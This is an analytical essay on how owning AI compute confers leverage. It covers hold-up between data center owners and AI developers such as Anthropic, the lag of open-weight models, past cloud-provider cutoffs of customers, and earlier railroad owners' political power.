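Another limit comes from experiments, which need compute as well as ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this with a standard economic formula. If compute and research labor start with equal weight, and both equal 1 today, it reads:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −0.2, adding researchers without limit shrinks the labor term toward zero, and the pace of progress approaches (½)^(−5) = 32 times today's. Forethought gives the cap as about 30. By the same formula, multiplying labor by 1,700 while holding compute fixed makes progress only about 12 times faster.

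This cap limits a large owner less than a small one. In this formula, progress stalls because the researchers run out of compute for their experiments. An owner with more chips can run more experiments, and its cap rises in proportion. A rival with excellent weights and brilliant AI researchers but few chips would have a low cap. Forethought's model therefore gives a reason to want more compute, while Trammell's argument about duplicated work and steps that must happen in order applies to large and small owners alike.

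Most of the work that keeps a government or company running isn't research. Two copies of a model can handle about twice as many benefit claims, tax returns or customer complaints as one. Extra copies eventually add less because the useful work runs out, but only once there are enough to handle a whole country's paperwork. The political argument depends mainly on work that can be divided this way, so the limits on research weaken it less than they weaken forecasts of runaway scientific progress.

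### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company can have plenty of chips and no leading model. Oracle and SpaceX, for example, both rent chips to developers with stronger models than theirs. Such a company can always run at least the best open-weight model, and can run far more copies of it than almost anyone else who downloads it. Open weights reduce the model developers' leverage but not the chip owners' advantage.

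How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends on the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open models also trailed by about seven months in a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The gap was smaller on Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities, where the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them in the institute's own cybersecurity tests, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

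The choice of questions may explain much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions can leak into its training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is about six or seven months, though ten months is plausible for some tasks. These figures cover only released models, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps a stronger model for its own use.

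A half-year lead could decide a cyberattack if one side's software can find a flaw that the other side's cannot. In routine work, a somewhat weaker model may do nearly as well and be much cheaper to run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how much work the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could support. Running today's most capable models nonstop, those chips would supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, the same chips would supply the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, but they show that an owner of many chips could accept a large drop in quality and make up part of it in volume.

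Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of agents behind the first estimate at 33 to 171 million, compared with 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. The same hardware can therefore run 11 to 58 times as many copies of the open model. This also helps small holders of compute, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance is still falling quickly.

Many organizations can afford the hardware to run one of these models. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 fits in the memory of three GB200 chips, which cost about $150,000 in total, or seven H100s. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about eight GB200s. Neither runs on an ordinary home computer, but smaller models can. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

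A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can therefore run a model that is about half a year behind the best. Any of them could serve a few thousand users with one or two racks. To run millions of copies, they would need tens of thousands of chips under the example's assumptions. Buying 50,000 H100-equivalents as GB200s would cost about $1 billion, not including buildings and power. Few organizations can spend that much, so most would have to rent, and they could run the model at that scale only as long as a data center owner agreed to host it.

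## How much power does a data center owner have over an AI company that rents from it?

How much a data center owner can demand from a tenant depends on what each side would lose if the lease ended. The tenant might be unable to keep running the service it sells, while the owner would have an empty building and perhaps a large loan to repay on it.

### Hold-up

An AI company that rents a data center risks what economists call hold-up, in which the owner raises the rent after the company has come to depend on the site. Before signing a contract, the company can make several owners compete for its business. Afterward, it adapts its software to the owner's chips, copies its data to the site and promises customers a service that runs there. Most of that work is worth little anywhere else, so the owner can raise the rent by almost as much as moving would cost without losing the tenant.

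Suppose a tenant pays $100 million a month. Another owner offers similar chips for $110 million, but moving would cost $360 million in engineering and lost sales. If the tenant needs the chips for two more years, the move adds $15 million a month:

highest rent the tenant will pay = rival's price + moving cost ÷ months of use = 110 + 360 ÷ 24 = $125 million

The owner has a limit too. If the tenant left, the building might stand empty for three months before someone else took it for $96 million a month. Ignoring running costs:

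lowest rent the owner will accept = next tenant's price × share of months occupied = 96 × 21 ÷ 24 = $84 million

At any rent between $84 million and $125 million, both companies are better off keeping the lease than ending it. The owner can push the rent toward the top of that range if the tenant can't easily leave, and the tenant can push it toward the bottom if the owner would struggle to replace it.

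A shortage of chips raises the whole range of possible rents. Suppose the rival now wants $150 million, and a new tenant would immediately pay $140 million. The rent will end up between $140 million and $165 million. Only $15 million of that comes from the cost of moving. The rest comes from scarcity, and the owner could charge it to any tenant. Good engineering can make moving cheaper, but it can't give other data centers spare chips to rent out.

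### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic had to describe its compute contracts when it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the new minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the amended filing of November 2. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports the SpaceX terms from the first version.

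| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
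| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the first three minimums, which total $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. They average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. After a further amendment, Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, stood at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

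Long contracts are the usual remedy for hold-up, because a supplier that has promised capacity at a set price can't threaten to withdraw it every year. The risk for Anthropic is that its customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future service. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for its chips, and it would have to ask its suppliers for easier terms.

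A contract also can't guarantee that the chips arrive. Anthropic warns in the filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which need compute for their AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic also warns that they could learn about its business from the compute it uses and compete better as a result. Companies list many possible risks in these documents, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done this. But a supplier running short has to decide whom to serve first. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late. If it passes such a delay on to Anthropic, Anthropic can cancel the missing block and keep its money, but it still won't have the chips.

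### Suppliers as shareholders

Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of its shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Google has promised up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain compute agreements. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Anthropic therefore receives some of this money only as it becomes a larger customer of its investors.

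The agreements cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Amazon has already reached its cap, so $6.2 billion of its older loans to Anthropic could not convert into shares. But each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps give Anthropic little protection against a supplier that wants a larger stake.

Anthropic's voting rules protect it better. The shares that Google and Amazon bought this year carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a nonvoting class of stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", and a company organized by the founders that has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders. A separate trust elects most of the board. Google and Amazon therefore can't outvote the founders, so any leverage they have must come from the compute and financing they provide.

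Owning shares in a customer also gives a supplier a reason for restraint. If Google pressured Anthropic hard enough to damage it, Google's stake would lose value. But Google would bear only its share of that loss, while keeping all of any gain to its competing AI business.

### SpaceX and the 90-day exit

Under the terms SpaceX published in June 2026, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips through May 2029, but after the first three months either company could end the agreements by giving 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that the short term was SpaceX's idea and that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

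By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic expected to reach in December. They also postponed the earliest date for giving notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that the agreements could now end in early April and at the end of May 2027.

A tenant given ninety days' notice does not have time to build a replacement data center, so it must find chips that someone has already installed. Musk says that SpaceX needs eight to nine months to bring a data center into operation and that competitors usually need two and a half years. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could exploit this by canceling the agreements and offering Anthropic the same chips at two to three times the price. Musk replied that the clause also exposes SpaceX, which will earn less if compute becomes plentiful and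 cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the exchange and adds that Palihapitiya was assuming that newly elected Democratic governors would slow data center construction. The threat depends on that kind of shortage, and in a glut Anthropic could give notice and ask for a discount.

SpaceX depends heavily on Anthropic too. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.03 billion. Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue by renting its compute, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Google pays $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

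SpaceX has played this dependence down. In a June letter, it told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of public companies, that capacity Anthropic gave up "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a reason to argue this, because it wanted to keep the contracts private, and a company must publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. Its own use for the chips may be smaller than the letter implied. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1, the first data center it rented to Anthropic, to its other sites for work on its Grok models. Other customers might still have taken the capacity quickly, given the shortage.

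Anthropic pays a high price for the flexibility of short-term commitments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under such commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill. Anthropic doesn't name the provider, but it acknowledges that this compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

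Either company could still end the arrangement. In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told financial analysts that the contracts would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take back all the compute, but that the opposite was more likely, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026). Both companies had an interest in looking ready to leave, so neither remark reliably predicts what they will do.

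### Can the owner judge what the tenant does?

Besides collecting rent from Anthropic, Musk has claimed a say in its conduct. When the companies announced the deal in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

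It was unclear whether the contract contained any such right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no mention of one in the official announcement, and SpaceX has resisted publishing the agreements. Gene Munster, an investor interviewed for the article, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining 20% risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. In July, Musk promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX then agreed to supply Anthropic with more chips.

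The missing clause will matter less from early 2027, when SpaceX will be able to give 90 days' notice for any reason, including disapproval of something Anthropic has published or refused to do. A right to reclaim the compute for harm would then only let SpaceX act sooner. Even without using either power, SpaceX could influence a tenant that wanted to avoid a dispute, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. This influence is closer to political power than a rent increase is, because it would affect what an AI company decides.

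### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI could not take its business to another cloud.

Microsoft's position proved useful in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days. The employees' loyalty and the value of their shares probably mattered more than Microsoft's chips, but few other companies could have promised hundreds of AI researchers the compute to continue their work.

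Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in stages. In January 2025 it allowed OpenAI to use other clouds for new capacity, but kept a right of first refusal, meaning OpenAI had to offer it the business first. That March, OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave. In October, Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal as part of a wider reorganization of OpenAI. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI had also agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years.

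OpenAI had spread its work over several data center owners, so no single supplier could shut down all of it, as Microsoft once could have. But OpenAI had made a very large promise to Microsoft in exchange for the freedom to choose its suppliers.

### What a tenant can do to protect itself

Having several suppliers helps only if the tenant can move work between them. Chips from different designers need different software, so a program tuned for Google's TPUs needs substantial rewriting to run well on Nvidia's GPUs. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. In the earlier example, such software would reduce the $360 million cost of moving, but it wouldn't lower the rival's price or help if the rival had no spare chips.

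Anthropic is also setting up data centers for itself, under the name Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and electricity and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Anthropic secures the space early but waits to commit to chips until it has a better idea of what it needs. It hopes these data centers will replace its expensive short-term compute.

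These data centers will reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it, but they won't make it independent. A partner that manages a building can still cut the power, and Anthropic doesn't own the chips it leases. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, is also offering it up to $42 billion of financing.

The new capacity may also come too late. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site, or can end early. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027, but SpaceX could take its chips back by the end of May. If compute is scarce that summer, Anthropic would be in its weakest bargaining position. It could ask Google, Amazon or Microsoft for more compute, or pay whatever SpaceX charged.

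### Do the largest owners always win?

Vipra and Myers West, critics of the technology industry, predicted this dependence in *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 report for the AI Now Institute. They argued that control of compute would entrench companies that were already dominant. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were vertically integrated, since they sold cloud services and also built AI products, and they had the money to buy scarce chips. A startup had to accept computing credits from one of them or sign some other deal. The big firms then had an incentive to make leaving difficult, and could collect rent from companies trying to compete with them.

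Three years later, the critics look right about the dependence but partly wrong about its effect. Anthropic has promised the three companies at least $276.2 billion, and each of them owns part of Anthropic. But renting didn't stop Anthropic from growing to $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it now competes directly with the companies it rents from.

Owners also need tenants, especially if they have borrowed heavily. A lender who finances a data center wants the owner to have a contract with a paying tenant, and evicting that tenant would put the loan at risk. Anthropic disclosed in November that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and Musk claimed in October that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies with no substantial revenue besides AI data centers. An owner that relies on loans and has little other revenue can't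 afford a long dispute with its main customer.

This protects tenants much less against Google, which can fund its data centers largely from its own profits. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, less than a fifth of Google's capital investment in 2025. Google could also use the chips for search, advertising or its own Gemini models as soon as Anthropic left. Amazon has more to lose, since Anthropic's $110 billion makes up about 19% of the cloud services its customers have contracted for but not yet received. But Amazon would still survive the loss more easily than a neocloud with one large tenant.

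An owner has little reason to negotiate with a small tenant, such as a startup that rents 200 chips, because losing it would hardly affect the owner's business. The startup's main advantage is that it can find 200 chips elsewhere much more easily than a larger tenant could find 325,000.

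## What happened when cloud providers cut customers off?

Cloud providers have cut off several well-known customers since 2010, and outsiders could see what happened next. A provider had little leverage over a customer that found a replacement within a week, and far more over one that had to close. It also matters who made the decision and on what grounds, how fast the provider acted, and whether a court helped.

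### Amazon, WikiLeaks and Parler

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on November 28, 2010. Attackers were flooding its Swedish servers with traffic, so it moved its site to Amazon's cloud. On November 30, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, called Amazon to ask why it was hosting WikiLeaks. Amazon removed the site the next day. It denied acting because of the government and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material that it had no rights to and that could injure people. The timing strongly suggests that the call played a part, but no law or court order required Amazon to act.

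WikiLeaks was back on Swedish servers within about a day, and volunteers soon set up more than a thousand copies of the site. It had much more trouble replacing its payment companies, because very few companies can move money around the world, whereas thousands can host a website. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations that December, and WikiLeaks said the following October that it had lost 95% of its revenue. Iceland's Supreme Court did not order Visa's local partner to resume processing until 2013.

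Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had a harder time finding a new host. On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. Amazon said that over the previous weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not remove such posts effectively. Apple and Google also dropped Parler's app.

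Parler sued on January 11, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued. She found that Parler was unlikely to win, partly because the contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its content rules.

Parler returned on February 15, 2021, five weeks after it went offline, through a small hosting company called SkySilk. There was no shortage of servers, and the delay came largely from other providers' reluctance to host Parler. A customer that is cut off may therefore struggle to find a new provider even when capacity is plentiful, if most providers share the first one's objection.

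### Microsoft and the sanctions lists

Nayara Energy runs India's second-largest single-site oil refinery. On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned the company because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it. Within days, Microsoft suspended the email and office software that Nayara's staff used.

Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to suspend service to Nayara. EU sanctions forbid companies under EU jurisdiction to make "economic resources" available to anyone on the sanctions list, and official guidance says these can include services. Microsoft's European staff and data centers may have helped serve Nayara. Christakis suggests that the safest course for a company in that position is to suspend service everywhere and work out the details later.

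Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored everything two days after the court issued it notice of the case, before the hearing, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Nayara credited the court. Microsoft said only that it was discussing the matter with the EU, so reassurance from the EU may have helped too. The episode shows that a lawsuit can make a provider reconsider quickly, but the court never had to decide whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the service.

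In 2019, Adobe announced that it would shut off its design and document software across Venezuela because of an American executive order. It restored service within weeks, after the US government gave it a license.

In 2022, the United States and Britain sanctioned Alfa Bank, the Russian parent of Amsterdam Trade Bank. Other banks blocked Amsterdam Trade Bank's accounts, and many of its digital suppliers told it that they couldn't continue serving it. It went bankrupt that April, before anyone could resolve these problems, even though it still had enough assets to cover its debts. Christakis blames both the blocked accounts and the lost software, so the case can't show what losing the software alone would have done.

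The facts are less clear in the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. Techzine reports that Microsoft says it stayed in contact with the court and refers to a "disconnection" of Khan's account, but won't explain what that word means. The court may therefore have closed the account itself.

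The sanctions gave whoever closed the mailbox a strong reason to do so. A US company that serves a person on the sanctions list risks criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news service Justice Info. The article also shows that replacing a whole institution's software is much harder than replacing one mailbox. In October 2025, the court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative. Months later it was still using Microsoft products, and outsiders could not tell how far the switch had got.

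### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, under its own rules rather than a government's. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had earlier reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services and found no violation of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). After the Guardian's report, it hired a law firm to conduct another review.

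On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. The rest of the Israeli military's contract stayed in place. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith cited a standard term that prohibits using Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Investigators had reviewed Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, but not the customer's data. Employees had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had fired at least five of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

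The unit appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, from a Dutch data center to another country within days of the Guardian's article, seven weeks before the cutoff. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Lawfare reports that Israeli officials told local newspapers they had backed up the data in advance and that the military's operations had not suffered, though officials would probably say this even if it were untrue. Still, the public investigation gave the unit a warning that Parler and Nayara never had, and the unit seems to have used it to move its data in time.

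### Has an AI developer lost its chips?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an owner cutting off a frontier developer from a large cluster that the developer was already using. The year's other cutoffs involved different services or smaller customers.

Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, had a major outage after Google Cloud suspended its account. Railway says Google did this by mistake and without warning (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). OpenAI stopped supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had recently bought, saying it had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to the service agreements (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*). Cursor lost access to models rather than chips, and other companies also sell models.

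Smaller AI companies have also had trouble getting chips. In April, The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting Nvidia chips to their own teams and their bigger customers, leaving startups short. A provider can do this without ending a contract early, by letting it run out and offering the chips to somebody else.

The closest thing to a mass cutoff is happening in Southeast Asia, where Chinese AI companies rent the Nvidia chips they can't buy. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply chips to a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An owner that keeps its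 Chinese customers without a license therefore risks losing its supply of new chips.

The rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so counts as about 16,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

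The rule still lets a Chinese company rent a few hundred chips, enough to serve a modest number of users but far too few to train a leading model. Sellers have reportedly gone further than the rule, telling neoclouds that they won't supply chips if the neocloud rents any capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This resembles Microsoft's caution over Nayara, since a seller loses less by refusing a lawful customer than by supplying an unlawful one.

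Data center owners felt the effects before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused related loans. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule, as relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

A week before the rule took effect, Chinese companies were already trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Unit 8200 could protect itself by moving its data early, but new leases offer Chinese companies little protection because the rule also covers existing services. It is too soon to say how much running capacity any Chinese developer will lose. SemiAnalysis expects that some may train their models in China and use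 foreign data centers only for inference.

### The cases compared

| Customer | Who decided | Ground | How fast | Recovery | Did a court help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, a day after a senator's staff called | Terms of service | Three days after the first cables | About a day | WikiLeaks didn't sue Amazon |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon | Terms of service | Little more than a day's notice | Five weeks | No, a judge refused an injunction |
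| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Its banks and digital suppliers | US and UK sanctions on its parent | Within weeks | Never | No |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed | US sanctions | Within about three months of the sanctions | Moved to Proton Mail | No |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Within days of the listing | Under two weeks | Probably, though Microsoft gave way before the hearing |
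| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Terms of service | Seven weeks after the Guardian's article | Reportedly moved its data before the cutoff | No |
| Chinese AI companies, 2026 | US government, then chip sellers | Export controls | 90 days to get a license | Too early to tell | No ruling so far |

Providers can cut customers off faster than courts usually rule. The judge in Parler's case ruled ten days after the site went offline, which was fast for a court but still a long outage for a social network. Sanctions or export controls prompted four of the seven cutoffs, and a senator's office was involved in a fifth. In those five cases the motive came from government, and the provider mainly supplied the means to cut the customer off. Only Parler and Unit 8200 lost service mainly because a company had judged their conduct. SpaceX claimed that kind of power when it reserved a right to reclaim compute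 from Anthropic.

How well customers recovered varied much more than how quickly they were cut off. WikiLeaks and Khan quickly replaced what they had lost because many companies sell it. Parler needed a host willing to accept its reputation. Amsterdam Trade Bank needed other banks to deal with it, and they all had the same reason to refuse under sanctions law.

### Could a large AI developer recover as quickly?

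An AI developer could save its model as easily as WikiLeaks saved its cables. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy all of Kimi K2.6 in 40 seconds. Even Unit 8200's 8,000 terabytes of data would take about a week to copy at that speed and would fit on 400 ordinary 20-terabyte data center disks.

An AI company that was cut off would struggle to replace its chips. Replacing the 325,000 chips in Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX one for one with new GB200s would cost about $16 billion, if Nvidia had enough to sell. Nobody keeps a cluster of that size idle for new customers, and a new one takes many months to build. Of the customers in the table, only the Chinese AI companies needed anything nearly as scarce, and their cases have only just begun.

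A developer might cope better than this suggests, partly because it could protect its paying customers by cutting research. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve users and half for R&D, roughly OpenAI's division in 2025. If a supplier takes away 20 units, the developer can keep serving everyone by cutting R&D from 50 units to 30. Users would notice nothing at first, but the company would do two-fifths less research than before while its rivals continued theirs. A developer that lost 60 units would have to turn customers away even if it stopped all research.

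The other reason is that somebody else will use the evicted tenant's chips, and may then need fewer from another owner. The market for Nvidia's B300 chips already shows this. Thousands have gone on sale since the US rule took effect, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Stan reports that rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. An American developer could now rent some of that capacity. But if SpaceX evicted Anthropic and kept the chips for its own models, that wouldn't free up capacity elsewhere, and Anthropic would have to outbid other companies for whatever chips became available.

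I think a rich developer with several suppliers would probably survive losing one, though the loss would be expensive and set its research back by months. A developer with a single supplier could lose most of its business before it found replacements. A small startup falls between WikiLeaks and Parler, because it needs few chips but has little money to bid for them in a shortage.

A lawsuit might do more for a large developer than it did for Parler. If Google or Amazon stopped serving Anthropic, it would be in obvious breach of contract. But American courts usually award money for a broken contract, and order a company to perform it only when money isn't an adequate remedy. A developer could argue that money is inadequate when there are no chips to buy with it. It's unclear whether a judge would accept that, and soon enough to matter. A lawsuit also wouldn't help against SpaceX once the contract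 lets SpaceX leave on 90 days' notice. The law has sometimes required railroads or telephone companies to serve every customer, but none of the cloud customers in the table won a ruling of that kind.

### Threats that leave no record

In all of these cases, a customer lost service or was about to. A provider with real leverage seldom has to cut off service, because a customer with no alternative will usually give in first. The public record is therefore misleading, since it tends to leave out the customers who gave in.

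Suppose providers threaten to cut off 100 customers unless they meet a demand, and only 20 of the customers have a good alternative. Of those 20, 15 refuse, as do 5 of the other 80. The providers cut off everyone who refuses, so newspapers report 20 cutoffs, and in 15 of them the customer soon finds another provider. A reader would conclude that three-quarters of customers can cope, when only one in five can.

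The real cases are also skewed because most of the customers faced no demand they could meet. Nayara couldn't get rid of its Russian shareholder in a week, and Khan couldn't lift the sanctions. Only Parler had something like a negotiation with its provider before being cut off, over how it removed violent posts. The cases are therefore good evidence of how readily providers obey governments and protect themselves from legal risk, but they reveal very little about what a provider could get out of a dependent customer if it tried.

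Hidden threats may still be rare. Large cloud companies want a reputation for reliability, and a customer that felt bullied could tell a journalist or a regulator. But a developer that shelved a product or softened a public statement to please its cloud provider would have strong reasons to give another explanation, and outsiders would rarely see the private emails that showed the real one unless the two companies ended up in court.

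## How did owners of earlier infrastructure gain political power, and what limited it?

Lawsuits, thefts and official inquiries long ago exposed the letters of railroad, oil and electricity executives, while emails between AI companies and their cloud providers are still mostly secret. The letters show owners, or their favored customers, gaining influence by paying politicians, controlling information, ruining rivals with unequal terms, and capturing their regulators. They often lost that influence, though it could take decades.

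### The Southern Pacific in California

By the late 1870s, the owners of the Central Pacific and Southern Pacific railroads controlled about 85% of California's track, and many farmers had no other practical way to ship their crops. The owners wanted the state to leave their rates and taxes alone, so they gave free passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors, paid for campaigns and hired lawyers across the state. In 1879, voters created an elected commission to control railroad rates, but it did little for thirty years.

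Some of the best evidence comes from the letters of Collis Huntington, one of the railroad's owners, who wrote frankly to his associate David Colton about which members of Congress he could win over and at what cost. Newspapers published the letters in 1883, after Colton's widow sued the owners. For state politics, Walton Bean's *Boss Ruef's San Francisco* (1952) reports that Abraham Ruef, the city's political boss, said he took $14,000 from the railroad's chief counsel in 1906. In return, Ruef delivered his delegates at the Republican convention to the railroad's candidate for governor, who won. Ruef went to prison for bribery, so his account alone is weak evidence, but the delegates did vote as he described.

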